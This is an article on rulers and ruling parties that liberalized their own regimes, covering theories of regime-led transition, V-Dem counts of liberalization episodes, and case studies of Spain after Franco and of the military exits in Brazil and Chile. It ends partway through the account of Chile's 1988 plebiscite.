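# Autocrats and ruling parties that chose to liberalize their own regimes

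## What it means for a regime to liberalize itself

Most rulers who govern without free elections try to keep doing so, and many lose power only when an army, a crowd or a foreign state takes it from them. A smaller number have opened or dismantled their regimes while still in command. After Francisco Franco died in 1975, men who had made their careers under him led Spain to free elections in less than two years. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had inherited a one-party state from his father, lifted martial law in Taiwan in 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev loosened Communist control of the Soviet Union, and F. W. de Klerk negotiated the end of white rule in South Africa. Generals in Brazil, Chile and Myanmar drew up plans to hand some or all of their power to civilians.

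These rulers controlled the army, the police and much of the press, and it is not obvious why they would give up the rules that kept them in power. Outside pressure does not always explain it. Huntington (1991), in *How Countries Democratize*, cites the Brazil specialist Alfred Stepan, who found no significant opposition, economic crisis or military defeat in Brazil when the generals began to liberalize. Standard theories of politics assume that politicians want to win office and keep it, as Geddes (2004) points out in *Authoritarian Breakdown*. Self-liberalization may fit that assumption better than it seems to. Some incumbents opened their regimes a little in order to prolong them, according to Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*. Some ruling parties expected to keep winning under free elections, which Dan Slater and Joseph Wong call conceding to thrive,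 and Daniel Treisman has counted many rulers who miscalculated. Others knew they might lose power and liberalized anyway.

### Liberalization, democratization and the people involved

A regime's incumbents are the leader and group that hold power, such as the generals who ruled Brazil after 1964. They liberalize when they loosen censorship, repression or limits on opposition, which does not necessarily put their hold on power at risk. When Taiwan's ruling Kuomintang ended martial law, for example, it kept control of the presidency and the legislature. Democratization changes the rules so that rulers can lose power in free elections. Taiwan had such rules by 2000, when the Kuomintang lost the presidential election. Political scientists call the first free national election after authoritarian rule a founding election. Spain held one in June 1977.

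People inside a regime rarely agree about how far to liberalize. Hardliners oppose any opening, while softliners favour some. Adolfo Suárez, the Spanish prime minister from 1976, was a softliner, and the Francoist officers who were angry when he legalized the Communist Party were hardliners. The terms come from the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell, who used them with Philippe Schmitter in their 1986 study *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*. *Guillermo O’Donnell’s ‘Thoughtful Wishing’ about Democracy and Regime Change* (Biekart 2015) reproduces their definitions. By these definitions, a softliner in the early years of a dictatorship may be indistinguishable from a hardliner and just as ready to use repression. Later, he increasingly believes that the regime will need some form of elections to justify itself and that it cannot wait too long before allowing certain freedoms.

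Leaders can liberalize a regime without wanting democracy. Huntington therefore divides reformers inside a regime into liberals, who want limited reform, and democratizers, who want competitive elections. He adds that liberals, and even outright opponents of reform, sometimes came to accept democracy once the dangers they had feared did not appear.

### Who takes the lead

Huntington classified 35 countries that had democratized or begun to liberalize between 1974 and 1990 according to who led the change. He called this run of changes the third wave. In 16 countries, he judged that the people in power led, a route he called transformation. In another 11, government and opposition acted together, usually by negotiation, which he called transplacement. In only six did the opposition lead and the regime collapse or get overthrown, which he called replacement. The remaining two, Grenada and Panama,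 changed through foreign intervention.

He argued that the regime-led route could work only when reformers were stronger than hardliners within the government, the government was stronger than the opposition, and moderates were stronger than extremists within the opposition. Spain met these conditions in 1976. The opposition demanded a clean break with Franco's legacy under a provisional government, but Suárez was strong enough to refuse and to work through Franco's own institutions.

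| Country | Route | What complicates the label |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Led by the regime | Little dispute; a model case for Huntington |
| Brazil | Led by the regime | Some scholars argue that the government lost control after the strikes of 1979–80 |
| Chile | Led by the regime | Augusto Pinochet expected to win the vote that he lost |
| Taiwan | Led by the regime | Liberalized but not yet democratic in 1990 |
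| Soviet Union | Led by the regime | Liberalized but not democratic in 1990; the state broke up in 1991 |
| South Korea | Negotiated | Ruling party and opposition both claim a large part |
| South Africa | Negotiated | P. W. Botha began change from above; de Klerk turned to negotiation |
| Indonesia | Outside Huntington's period | Protest drove out President Suharto in 1998, but his own vice-president then opened the system |
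| Myanmar | Outside Huntington's period | The army led the opening and reversed it by a coup in 2021 |
| China | No democratic opening | The party treated democratic opposition as treason to the state |

Huntington conceded that the line between regime-led and negotiated change is fuzzy and that every case mixed elements of more than one route. A more serious limit is that he classifies transitions by who held the initiative, regardless of what that person wanted. In Chile, Pinochet put his rule to a vote, wrongly believing he would win, and Indira Gandhi made the same mistake in India. Huntington counts both cases as transformations, so his 16 regime-led transitions include some in which the ruler did not choose to leave.

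The kind of regime also affected the route it took. Military rulers could withdraw more easily because they had almost never claimed to be permanent and had barracks to go back to. All the military regimes in Huntington's set either led the change or negotiated it, except three that collapsed after defeats (Argentina, Greece and Panama). Military rulers almost always asked for exit guarantees, which were promises that they would not be prosecuted for what they had done in office and that civilians would not interfere with the army as an institution. A ruling party has no barracks to go back to, and it must give up its monopoly and separate its property, militias and officials from those of the state, but it can compete for office again at the next election. Personal dictators were the least willing to go, and in Spain the opening had to wait until the dictator died.

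### Splits inside the regime

O'Donnell and Schmitter made a stronger claim than Huntington about how transitions start. They wrote in 1986 that every transition begins as a direct or indirect consequence of important divisions within the authoritarian regime itself. On this view, mass protest matters less than whether some of the incumbents conclude that the regime cannot go on as it is. The idea is appealing because a dictator needs the cooperation of officers, ministers and party officials, and when they disagree about the future, an order to repress becomes harder to carry out.

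The evidence behind the claim was narrow. Schmitter recalls in *Reflections on ‘Transitology’* that he and O'Donnell had almost no earlier literature and relied mostly on case studies by other members of their project. Geddes checked the claim against later events and found that it did not generalize well. It fitted the military governments of Latin America and Greece. Factions certainly existed in Spain and Portugal, but she found the argument that they caused the change less persuasive. Most transitions after the Soviet collapse did not begin with a split in the old regime, and in Africa the pressure more often came from below.

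Geddes explains that splits affect military regimes and ruling parties differently. Most professional officers care more about the survival and unity of the army than about who governs, and they most fear one part of the army fighting another. She models their choice as a coordination game in which one faction would rather govern and another would rather stay in barracks, but each prefers moving together to acting alone. A faction that attempts a coup without support risks dismissal, court martial or execution, and the officers who stayed loyal are also left with a weakened army. For the same reason, when a serious disagreement threatens to divide the officer corps of a military regime, both sides may prefer returning to barracks together to fighting over whether to stay in power. Factions in a ruling party all do better in office than out of it, so they have reason to stick together however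 much they quarrel.

If Geddes is right, the split thesis explains cases like Brazil better than Taiwan or the Soviet Union, where leaders of entrenched parties began the opening even though party factions had strong incentives to close ranks. A more general weakness is that almost any government has divisions, so a historian who knows that a regime opened will have little trouble finding some. The real test is whether equally divided regimes stayed closed. China's leadership was deeply split over the protests in the spring of 1989, but the hardliners won and the regime did not open.

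### How many openings end in democracy

Judging the famous cases requires knowing how openings usually turn out. The best count comes from *Episodes of liberalization in autocracies* (Wilson, Medzihorsky and colleagues, 2022), by researchers working with Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that has thousands of country experts rate political institutions. The paper uses V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, the extent of voting rights, and freedom of association and expression. An episode begins when an autocracy's score rises by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts only if the total rise eventually reaches at least 0.1. It ends with the last yearly rise of at least 0.01 before the score falls clearly or stands still for five years, or before the country returns to closed autocracy, the category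 for regimes without meaningful multiparty elections.

An episode counts as a success only if the country becomes at least an electoral democracy, holds a founding election under those conditions and lets the winner take office. Wilson and colleagues found 383 episodes in 164 countries between 1900 and 2019. Of these, 145 (38 per cent) succeeded, 226 failed and 12 were still under way. The most common failure was a reversal, with 123 cases. In Bolivia, for example, a military coup in 1964 ended the political opening that began with the 1952 revolution. In another 87 cases, the regime stopped halfway and stayed there. This happened in Guinea, where Lansana Conté took power in a coup, introduced a new constitution, won the presidency and kept his majority through several elections that his opponents called fraudulent. In the other 16 cases, the country reached the threshold of democracy but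 never held the founding election.

Successful and failed episodes both lasted about five years on average, but their outcomes varied with when they began. Most episodes that began soon after the Second World War failed. Most that began between the mid-1970s and about the end of the Cold War succeeded, and after that successes and failures were roughly equal in number. Spain, Brazil, Chile and Taiwan all opened during the period when most episodes succeeded.

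The 38 per cent is not a success rate for self-liberalization, because Wilson and colleagues deliberately ignore motive. Their episodes include openings that followed coups and revolutions, as well as Trinidad and Tobago's long progress under British colonial rule. No study of similar scale is limited to rulers who chose to liberalize.

More recent figures should also be read with care. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 18 countries moving towards democracy in 2025 and 44 moving away from it, compared with 27 and 12 twenty years earlier. The world now has 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. They also give a success rate of 70 per cent for autocracies that start to democratize, well above the earlier figure of 38 per cent, but this is based on ten countries whose episodes were still under way, seven of which had become democracies. The list excludes countries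 whose progress has stopped. Tunisia was dropped in 2025. Its score had risen when elections returned after President Kais Saïed's seizure of power in 2021, and then fell again.

Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026) gives a third figure, from the work of V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg. Of 110 countries that went through at least one episode of democratization between 1970 and 2024, 60, or 55 per cent, were democracies at the end of that period. This figure counts countries, some of which tried more than once, and it reflects later relapses into autocracy. Indonesia, for example, was a democracy for more than two decades, but Nord and colleagues have classed it as an autocracy since 2024. The older figure of somewhat under two in five remains the better guide to the chance that a given opening leads to democracy.

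### The famous cases are not typical

Histories of democratization often discuss Spain but seldom Guinea. People remember the openings that went furthest, but studying only these shows what successful reformers had in common, not whether the failures had it too. A skilful prime minister, a moderate opposition or a growing economy may have been just as common where the army returned to power.

A second gap separates regimes that opened from regimes that never did. Wilson and colleagues tested whether familiar explanations of democracy, including income, economic growth, the spread of power across social groups and the character of neighbouring countries, could predict which regimes would open and which openings would succeed. These factors predicted success well. Given one episode that succeeded and one that failed, the statistical models identified the success more than 87 per cent of the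 time, using only conditions from before the opening. Most of the same factors were at best weakly related to the decision to open, although openings were more likely when many other countries were opening too. The researchers left out protests and revolutions, and they had no measure of what a leader believed or whom he listened to. Whether a regime opens may well depend on such things, which is a reason to study individual rulers closely despite the small number of cases.

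The number of cases also depends on the dataset and its rules. Haggard and Kaufman compared two widely used datasets and found that only 55 per cent of the transitions to democracy in one appeared in the other, even when they allowed the dates to differ by two years. V-Dem's rules also exclude small openings. A ruler who eases censorship for a year or two, dislikes what follows and tightens it again will usually move the index by less than 0.1, so his attempt is not counted, even among the 226 failures.

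## Spain: Franco's parliament votes for free elections

On 18 November 1976, almost a year after Franco's death, his parliament followed the regime's own rules in approving a law that replaced it with an elected legislature.

### The succession

Franco had ruled since he won the Civil War in 1939. The 1947 Law of Succession made Spain a kingdom without a king and let him choose one. Don Juan de Borbón, the son of the last king, had the best dynastic claim, but in 1945 he had publicly called on Franco to make way for a constitutional monarchy. Franco turned instead to Don Juan's son, Juan Carlos, who had come to Spain in 1948 at age ten. Franco oversaw his schooling and military training, and the prince seldom contradicted the official line in public. In July 1969 Juan Carlos swore loyalty to Franco and to the principles of the Movement, the only legal party, and the parliament, the Cortes,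 confirmed him as successor.

That December Franco told television viewers that everything was "tied up, and well tied up". *Atado y mal atado* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 2014) explains that his arrangements were less secure than he thought. In 1956 the minister José Luis de Arrese had proposed giving the Movement the power to remove a future king who abandoned its doctrine. The plan failed because the Church objected and Franco disliked having a body that could limit his own powers. The remaining safeguards were the king's oath, the army's vigilance and the Fundamental Laws, constitutional texts that the regime's own institutions could amend.

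### Arias Navarro's reform

After Franco died on 20 November 1975, King Juan Carlos kept the dictator's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro. Arias and his interior minister, Manuel Fraga, planned to liberalize the regime without democratizing it. Voters would elect a lower house, but an upper house representing the regime's official bodies could veto its laws, and the government would still answer to the king. The plan allowed Socialists to take part but excluded Communists.

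The opposition held out for a clean break and an amnesty for political prisoners. Strikes spread in the first three months of 1976, and on 3 March police killed five people in the Basque city of Vitoria. Hardliners, whom the press called the bunker, thought the reform too radical. On 9 June the Cortes approved a law permitting "political associations", a euphemism for parties. A companion bill due for debate the same day would have removed the criminal penalties for party membership, but Arias withdrew it because he feared defeat. Belonging to a party therefore remained a crime for several weeks after the Cortes had voted to allow parties.

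Arias also got on badly with the king. Arias felt he owed his first loyalty to Franco, and in April he would not let Juan Carlos read a major speech in advance. Juan Carlos asked Arias to resign on 1 July. Most histories conclude that the Arias reform had failed by then, but Sánchez-Cuenca argues that the king dismissed Arias before anyone knew whether it would pass. The National Council, the Movement's senior assembly, was hostile to the reform but could only advise, and Suárez later overrode the council without much trouble.

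By law, King Juan Carlos had to pick the next prime minister from three names put forward by the Council of the Realm. Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, his former law teacher, presided over both the council and the Cortes. He led the council's members through rounds of elimination that left Adolfo Suárez on the list, though with fewer votes than the other two candidates. Suárez was 43 and had run the Movement under Arias. Sánchez Navarro (1990) recounts in *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes* that share prices fell on all three Spanish stock exchanges and that the best-known reformers in the old cabinet refused to serve under him. Both Suárez and the king proved to be covert democrats, leaders whom insiders had chosen to preserve the regime but who then dismantled it.

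### A law to replace the laws

In July the new government declared that sovereignty lay with the people and promised a general election by the end of June 1977. Fernández-Miranda's legal method was to go "from the law to the law". Franco's Fundamental Laws allowed amendments if two-thirds of the Cortes approved them and voters then ratified them in a referendum. The government would use this procedure once, to pass an eighth Fundamental Law that created an elected parliament and gave it an easier way to amend the laws. That parliament could then replace the other seven. Officers and officials who had sworn to uphold Franco's laws would never face a moment when no law was in force.

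The hardline deputy Blas Piñar argued that the amendment procedure could not change the principles in the Law of Principles of 1958, because the law described them as permanent and unalterable. Fernando Suárez, a former minister who defended the bill (and was not related to the prime minister), replied that the Law of Principles had the same rank as the other Fundamental Laws, so the same procedure applied to it.

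Fernández-Miranda delivered his draft on 23 August. Gutiérrez Carreras (2017), in *Antecedentes de la Ley para la Reforma Política*, finds its essentials in earlier proposals, although many accounts treat Fernández-Miranda as its sole inventor. Alfonso Osorio, who became one of Suárez's deputies, had suggested in April that voters elect a 350-member Cortes, which could then reform the constitution. Fernández-Miranda's draft still gave professional bodies seats in the Senate, but a cabinet committee removed those seats.

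The final text, *Ley 1/1977, de 4 de enero, para la Reforma Política* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1977), has only five articles and a few supplementary provisions. Adult Spaniards would elect 350 deputies to a Congress and 207 senators, and the king could appoint more senators, up to a fifth of the number elected. Either the government or the Congress could propose constitutional changes, which needed an absolute majority in each chamber, or in a joint session if the two could not agree, and then a referendum. The law did not legalize parties or make the government answerable to parliament, and it let the government write the detailed rules for the first election.

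### The vote of 18 November

Suárez explained the plan to the military commanders on 8 September, two days before his cabinet approved it. They asked for guarantees of national unity but did not object to the plan as a whole, though his first deputy prime minister, General Fernando de Santiago, resigned two weeks later.

The greatest danger to the bill came from Alianza Popular (AP), a new coalition of former ministers around Fraga. Early polls suggested that an alliance of the right would win the election easily, and AP wanted a majority voting system to weaken the urban left. It threatened to abstain, and Osorio counted 183 deputies as close to it. But the opposition parties outside the Cortes might boycott the election if it lacked proportional representation. On the last morning of the debate, ministers offered a compromise. Seats in Congress would be allocated proportionally, but small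 parties would have to pass a threshold. Each province would be a constituency with a guaranteed minimum of deputies, which favoured the conservative countryside. Osorio checked through an intermediary that the opposition could accept this, and AP agreed.

The figures usually given for the vote match the government's record in Presidencia del Gobierno's *Reforma Constitucional* (1976): 425 in favour, 59 against, 13 abstentions and 34 absent. The bill needed two-thirds of the 497 members present, or 332 votes, so it passed with 93 to spare. It would have failed if most of AP's sympathizers had abstained.

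The referendum followed on 15 December. The main opposition parties asked people to abstain, and the government controlled television. The official provisional count put turnout at 77.4 per cent, with 94.2 per cent of voters in favour. Later totals in MDWiki's *1976 Spanish political reform referendum* give a turnout of 77.7 per cent. Some accounts report 97.4 per cent in favour because they leave out blank and spoiled papers. In the Basque Country, where protest had been strongest, only 53.9 per cent voted.

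### Why the deputies voted themselves out of existence

Hardliners had warned throughout the debate that the bill would end the regime, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the vote. The harder question is why the chamber passed the bill only months after resisting Arias's cautious plan. To answer it, Sánchez-Cuenca (2012), in *El cambio político en la transición española*, followed all 531 members through four episodes in 1976: a hardliners' protest letter in May, the votes on political associations and the penal code, and the vote on Suárez's law. Half the chamber, 269 members, never opposed reform. Another 72 voted against Suárez's law or abstained. The outcome depended on the remaining 190, who had opposed reform at least once earlier but did not oppose Suárez's law. This count treats the 34 absentees as supporters, so between 156 and 190 members switched to a yes, and even the lower number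 was enough to decide the result.

Hope of a career in the new system seems to explain the vote only in part. One deputy drew laughter and applause by saying that his colleagues were all wondering how to get back in. Sánchez Navarro found more support among deputies with a local following than among those who owed their seats to the Movement or the official trade union. Older and longer-serving deputies, who had less career ahead of them, were more likely to withhold support. But only 145 of the 531 deputies stood for any party in 1977, and whether they stood had no significant relation to how they had voted. Some may have hoped for posts in public companies or the civil service, which these figures don't cover. Ambition also doesn't explain the change since June, because Arias's plan offered Francoist politicians a safer future than Suárez's did.

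The bargain over electoral rules mattered most to AP's leaders, who expected to keep power under the new system, much like a ruling party that concedes democracy because it expects to thrive under it. Enrique Thomas de Carranza, one of AP's founders, had signed the protest letter and opposed both of Arias's bills, yet he voted for Suárez's. However, the wider group of deputies that Osorio listed as close to AP supported the bill at no higher a rate than the rest of the chamber. The list is incomplete, and AP could not impose discipline on its sympathizers. AP also did worse in the 1977 election than its leaders had expected. Of the 54 deputies who stood for AP, 10 won seats, compared with 27 of the 31 who stood for Suárez's party.

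Obedience to the crown fits the timing better. Franco had appointed Arias, so deputies could oppose him without defying the king, but Juan Carlos had chosen Suárez himself. In his political testament, Franco had also asked his followers to be as loyal to the new king as they had been to him. Miguel Primo de Rivera, a nephew of the founder of the fascist Falange, signed the protest letter in May, voted against the penal code reform in July and presented Suárez's bill in November. The military vote fits this explanation less well. The king was commander-in-chief, so soldiers should have been the most obedient deputies, but 13 of the 28 voted no. Four of the 14 who voted yes were members of the government. Sánchez-Cuenca estimates that being an officer raised the chance of withholding support by 20 percentage points.

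Strikes do not explain the change between June and November, because they stayed fairly low throughout. The opposition's general strike on 12 November was the largest since Franco's death, but it did not come close to stopping the country. The political scientist Josep Maria Colomer has argued that Suárez could frighten Francoist hardliners by threatening to join the opposition's clean break. Sánchez-Cuenca found no sign of such a threat in the debate or in the weeks before it, when Suárez was refusing to negotiate with the opposition.

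Fernández-Miranda's control of procedure did make resistance harder. He put the bill on a fast track, held a single vote on the whole text once the electoral amendment had passed, and required each deputy to vote publicly by name. *Keeping up Appearances* attributes the law's passage to such manoeuvres. The fast track alone cannot explain it, since hardliners were already complaining about it in May and still went on to resist Arias. The single vote was new. Under Arias, a deputy could support one measure and reject the next, and 92 of them voted for associations and then against the penal code. The government may also have arranged for some opponents to be away. More than half of the absentees represented the official union, and ten of its deputies were reportedly on their way to a congress in Panama. Their absence did not decide the result, because the 425 votes in favour would have made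 a two-thirds majority even in a full chamber.

Sánchez-Cuenca argues that most deputies wanted above all to avoid ending up in an isolated minority, so each voted as he expected the others to vote. The king's choice of Suárez, the generals' consent and AP's support gave them reasons to expect a large majority for the bill, and the single vote left no room for half-measures. If this is right, the deputies who switched should resemble those who had always supported reform, while those who refused should look different. He finds roughly this pattern in age, seniority and type of seat, but concedes that the statistics are not fully conclusive, and nobody can observe what the deputies expected. The explanation is also compatible with ambition as a motive, since a politician who wants a future has good reason to join the winning side. It implies that the result was less secure than the margin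 suggests, because many of the same deputies might have voted no in a secret ballot.

### What protest contributed

Sánchez-Cuenca argues that the regime acted alone until the 1977 election and that the important pacts came afterwards, although many accounts describe the Spanish transition as a pact between reformers and the opposition. In September 1976 an opposition spokesman asked for a negotiated electoral law, impartial television and a coalition government, and the government granted none of these in full. Most strikers were demanding better pay and conditions, no more than 20 per cent of people surveyed supported a clean break, and the police could still contain the protests. Demonstrations and strikes fell sharply after March 1976.

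The historian Ferran Gallego and the sociologist José María Maravall give protest more credit. Sánchez-Cuenca agrees with them that, without pressure from below, the incumbents would have had little reason to go beyond cosmetic changes. The killings at Vitoria and other acts of repression also discredited Arias and made his limited opening harder to sustain. The opposition also influenced the compromise on electoral rules. It had no votes in the Cortes, but ministers consulted it because a boycott would have defeated the purpose of the election. Protest therefore helps explain how far the reform went, even though the regime chose its timing and legal form.

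The choices made by the two sides may have had little effect on whether Spain eventually became a democracy. After the dictatorships in Portugal and Greece fell, Spain was the only country in Western Europe that was not a democracy, and a model that Sánchez-Cuenca cites gives a country at Spain's income level an 85 per cent probability of being one. Such a model cannot predict when the change will come or how violent it will be.

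### The Communists, the amnesty and the army

In September 1976 Suárez was deliberately vague with the generals about the Communist Party's future, and many officers believed he had ruled out legalizing it. In January 1977 far-right gunmen murdered five people at a labour lawyers' office in Madrid, and the Communists' orderly behaviour at the funeral reassured many who had feared them. Suárez secretly met the party's leader, Santiago Carrillo, in February and legalized the party on 9 April, during the Easter holiday. The navy minister resigned. The army's senior council expressed revulsion but accepted the decision as a matter of discipline. The party soon accepted the monarchy and the national flag.

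In the founding election of 15 June 1977, Suárez's new Union of the Democratic Centre won 34 per cent of the vote and 165 of the 350 seats in Congress. The Socialists won 29 per cent, the Communists 9 and AP 8. The softliners had kept power, but only 37 of the 557 members of the new parliament had sat in Franco's last Cortes, which had made the election possible. Left and right had almost equal support, so neither could easily write a constitution alone. They negotiated one, which voters approved in December 1978.

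The new parliament also passed an amnesty in October 1977. An earlier one, in July 1976, had excluded people whose offences had harmed or endangered others. The new law covered political killings and protected officials and police who had violated people's rights under Franco. It worked as an exit guarantee, but was unusual in coming after the founding election and with the votes of Socialists and Communists, some of whom had been in Franco's prisons. The Francoist deputies had voted for reform in 1976 without any such guarantee in the reform law.

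The army remained the main threat. By early 1981 the Basque separatist group ETA was killing officers, and many commanders saw regional self-government as the break-up of Spain. Suárez had resigned after losing the support of much of his party. On 23 February, as Congress voted on his successor, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into the chamber and held the deputies at gunpoint. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters led other commanders to believe that the king approved. Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders to deny it, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution. Milans withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered later that day.

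Several commanders had waited to learn where the king stood before they chose a side, just as doubtful deputies had looked for signs of his wishes in 1976. Franco had wanted the regime to outlive him, so he had told his officers to obey Juan Carlos. In 1981 their obedience helped save the democracy that had replaced the regime. Juan Carlos has since presented democracy as his aim from the beginning. The courts sentenced Tejero and Milans to 30 years in prison. In October 1982 the Socialists won an absolute majority and took office peacefully.

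## Brazil, Chile and Myanmar: armies that planned their own exit

Military rulers are usually more careful to protect themselves than Franco's deputies, who voted for reform without any promise of protection. In Brazil, Chile and Myanmar, ruling officers scheduled a return to elected government years in advance and wrote their own privileges into the rules, but none of the transitions went as planned. Brazil's generals lost the power to choose the next president, Pinochet lost a vote he had expected to win, and Myanmar's army overthrew a government elected under the army's own constitution.

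### Why soldiers leave sooner than parties

Geddes argues that most officers would rather leave office together than see the army split, which implies that military regimes should be short-lived. Geddes (1999) tested this on 163 authoritarian regimes in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*. Military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, compared with about 15 for personal dictatorships and almost 23 for single-party regimes. Officers also left under milder economic conditions. Income per head was still growing by 0.4 per cent in the year before the average military regime ended, but fell by about 4 per cent in the year before the average single-party regime ended.

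All but the most senior officers can usually return to barracks and resume their careers, often with higher pay and budgets from nervous civilian successors. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) note in *Military Rule* that outgoing officers seldom try to win the election that replaces them. Military incumbents took part in 19 per cent of transitional elections, compared with 83 per cent for ruling parties. Incumbents on the ballot are much more likely to harass the opposition. Nearly 62 per cent of the military regimes that ended between 1946 and 2010 gave way to democracy, against less than 45 per cent of ruling-party regimes and 36 per cent of personal dictatorships. Countries under military rule tended to be richer, which explains part of the gap, but in Geddes's earlier data a difference remained after she allowed for that.

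The argument applies to armies that rule as institutions, in which senior officers can restrain the leader. A strongman who has escaped that restraint is more likely to face prison, exile or death when he falls, so he has more reason to hold on to power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018) that one-man control makes military-led regimes last longer. Brazil's officers avoided such control by changing presidents regularly. In Chile, the other commanders accepted Pinochet as head of the junta because he was the most senior and seemed to respect rules. He then controlled army promotions for 16 years and filled the upper ranks with loyal men. Geddes places his regime between the military and personal types. The finding about duration is an average, and Brazil's collegial regime lasted 21 years, longer than Pinochet's.

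Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* offers a different explanation, based on the ruler's own safety. A deposed general might return by force, so the next dictator has reason to kill or imprison him. In a democracy, skill with violence counts for less in choosing leaders, so an ex-ruler is less of a threat. This gives the ruler himself a reason to leave, while Geddes's theory mainly gives one to the officers below him, whose aims in Chile differed from the ruler's.

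### Brazil rewrites the rules as it goes

General Ernesto Geisel became president of Brazil in March 1974 and promised an opening that would be "slow, gradual and secure". The economy had been growing by around 10 per cent a year, and the army had crushed the urban guerrillas. Huntington had advised the government on how to relax its rule. Brazil already held limited elections for Congress between the two legal parties, the pro-government ARENA and an official opposition, the MDB. But Institutional Act No. 5 of 1968 let the president close Congress, remove elected politicians and deny habeas corpus to people accused of political crimes.

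Geisel and his chief strategist, General Golbery do Couto e Silva, wanted to make the regime more acceptable and to bring its security services back under control. Alfred Stepan thought the second aim especially important. The units that hunted and tortured leftists had become autonomous within the army and threatened the chain of command. This is close to what Geddes's theory would predict, although the danger came from a part of the army that military rule had created.

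Geisel did not oppose repression in principle. In April 1974 the director of the CIA reported that the new president had agreed to continue the summary execution of dangerous subversives, as long as his intelligence chief, General João Figueiredo, approved each case. Five years later Figueiredo succeeded Geisel and signed the amnesty. Both men fit O'Donnell and Schmitter's description of early softliners.

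The plan went wrong at the first election, in November 1974. Geisel allowed the parties fairly free use of television, and the MDB won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake. It also won more than a third of the lower house, enough to block constitutional amendments. Geisel let the result stand, but before the 1976 local elections the government limited television campaigning to little more than the candidates' names, photographs and careers.

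Army hardliners objected to the opening throughout. In October 1975 the journalist Vladimir Herzog died under torture at an army facility in São Paulo, and a metalworker died there three months later. Geisel then dismissed the regional commander. In October 1977 he also dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, who was trying to become the next president with hardline support. The emergency powers that Geisel used against the opposition also made it harder for hardliners to challenge him.

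He used them most openly in April 1977. The MDB had blocked a reform of the courts, so Geisel closed Congress for two weeks and decreed changes that became known as the April Package. State electoral colleges, which ARENA mostly controlled, would choose a third of the senators, whom Brazilians called "bionic" senators. Governors, whom voters had been due to elect directly in 1978, would again be elected indirectly. Constitutional amendments would need only an absolute majority, which ARENA had. The next year the MDB's Senate candidates received several million more votes than ARENA's, but the government kept a comfortable majority of seats.

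With its majority secure, the regime could safely give up some of its coercive powers. Institutional Act No. 5 lapsed on 1 January 1979, though the government kept milder emergency powers. Figueiredo took office in March, and an amnesty law followed in August. It brought exiles home and restored political rights, which the opposition had campaigned for. It also covered crimes "connected" with political ones, and the courts read this as protecting soldiers and police who had tortured or killed prisoners. The military's exit guarantee was therefore part of a law that the regime's opponents wanted, passed six years before the generals left power.

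Later in 1979 the government dissolved both parties. ARENA continued under a new name, the PDS, while the opposition split into several parties, as Golbery had hoped. When some of them looked likely to cooperate in the 1982 elections, the government banned alliances and required voters to choose candidates from the same party for every office. The rule partly backfired, because one moderate opposition party responded by merging into the PMDB, the MDB's successor. Opposition candidates won 10 of the 22 governorships at stake, including São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Minas Gerais, and the PDS lost its majority in the lower house.

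The generals had prepared for this in June 1982 by restoring the two-thirds requirement for constitutional amendments and changing the electoral college that would choose the next president. Each state assembly would send six delegates whatever the state's population, which favoured the small states where the PDS was strong. In early 1984 enormous crowds demanded that voters elect the president directly. On 25 April an amendment to allow this received 298 votes in the lower house, 22 short of the 320 needed for two-thirds. It would have passed the house easily under the rule Geisel had imposed in 1977.

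The electoral college still did not elect the president the government party wanted. The PDS nominated Paulo Maluf, a former governor of São Paulo whom many of its own politicians disliked. A large group broke away and supported the PMDB's candidate, Tancredo Neves, a cautious conservative who had reassured senior officers that he would not seek revenge. Neves won by 480 votes to 180 in January 1985. He fell ill on the eve of his inauguration and died in April, so the presidency went to his running mate, José Sarney, who had led the PDS until a few months before the vote. Brazilians did not elect a president directly until 1989.

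The record suggests that changing the rules let the generals delay a defeat or make it smaller, but not control the process. Each election gave the opposition offices, money and organization that the generals had to take into account when they next changed the rules. Cancelling elections would have meant returning power to the security men whom Geisel had spent years bringing under control. The generals ended up with a moderate civilian successor and an amnesty, which mattered more to most officers than which party governed. Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the amnesty in 2010.

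### Chile puts a date in the constitution

Chile's officers set out their timetable in a single document, a new constitution that Pinochet's government spent seven years preparing, mostly in secret. According to Albertus and Menaldo (2018), in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, an appointed commission wrote a draft, a council of former presidents and officials revised it, and the junta then made its own changes. In September 1980 the regime held a referendum under a state of emergency and announced 67 per cent in favour. Swissinfo reports that the ballot paper placed the Yes option inside the national emblem, and that some districts recorded far more votes than eligible voters.

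The constitution gave Pinochet an eight-year term from March 1981. In 1988 the commanders would propose one candidate for the next eight years, and voters would accept or reject him in a plebiscite. If they rejected him, Pinochet would remain for about another year while the country held an open election. The political scientist Robert Barros argues that the other commanders wanted fixed rules partly to stop Pinochet from dominating them. The junta's decisions had to be unanimous, and the constitution kept it as a legislature separate from the president. A new Constitutional Tribunal could also overrule the government. In 1985 it required an independent electoral court to oversee the plebiscite, which made it much harder to repeat the fraud of 1980.

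Pinochet, who became the candidate, had reasons to expect a victory, though he lost. He had won the two earlier votes he had called, although neither was fair. The economy had recovered from the crash of 1982–83 and was growing quickly. The state dominated television and had spent years warning that the alternative was a return to the shortages and conflict of 1973. The regime's opponents had long disagreed about whether to take part, since registering to vote seemed to mean accepting Pinochet's constitution. But by 1988 most had joined a coalition for the No, which eventually included seventeen parties. The government allowed the coalition fifteen minutes of television a night in the last month of the campaign.

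The coalition assumed the government might lie about the result. Volunteers watched the count at nearly every polling table in the country, took copies of the tallies and sent them to the coalition's computer centres. On the evening of 5 October the interior ministry released early figures from a small number of tables that showed Pinochet ahead, and then almost stopped reporting. The opposition's count showed No winning clearly, as did a separate count by independent observers. Soon after midnight the air force commander, General Fernando Matthei, told reporters outside the presidential palace that No appeared to have won.

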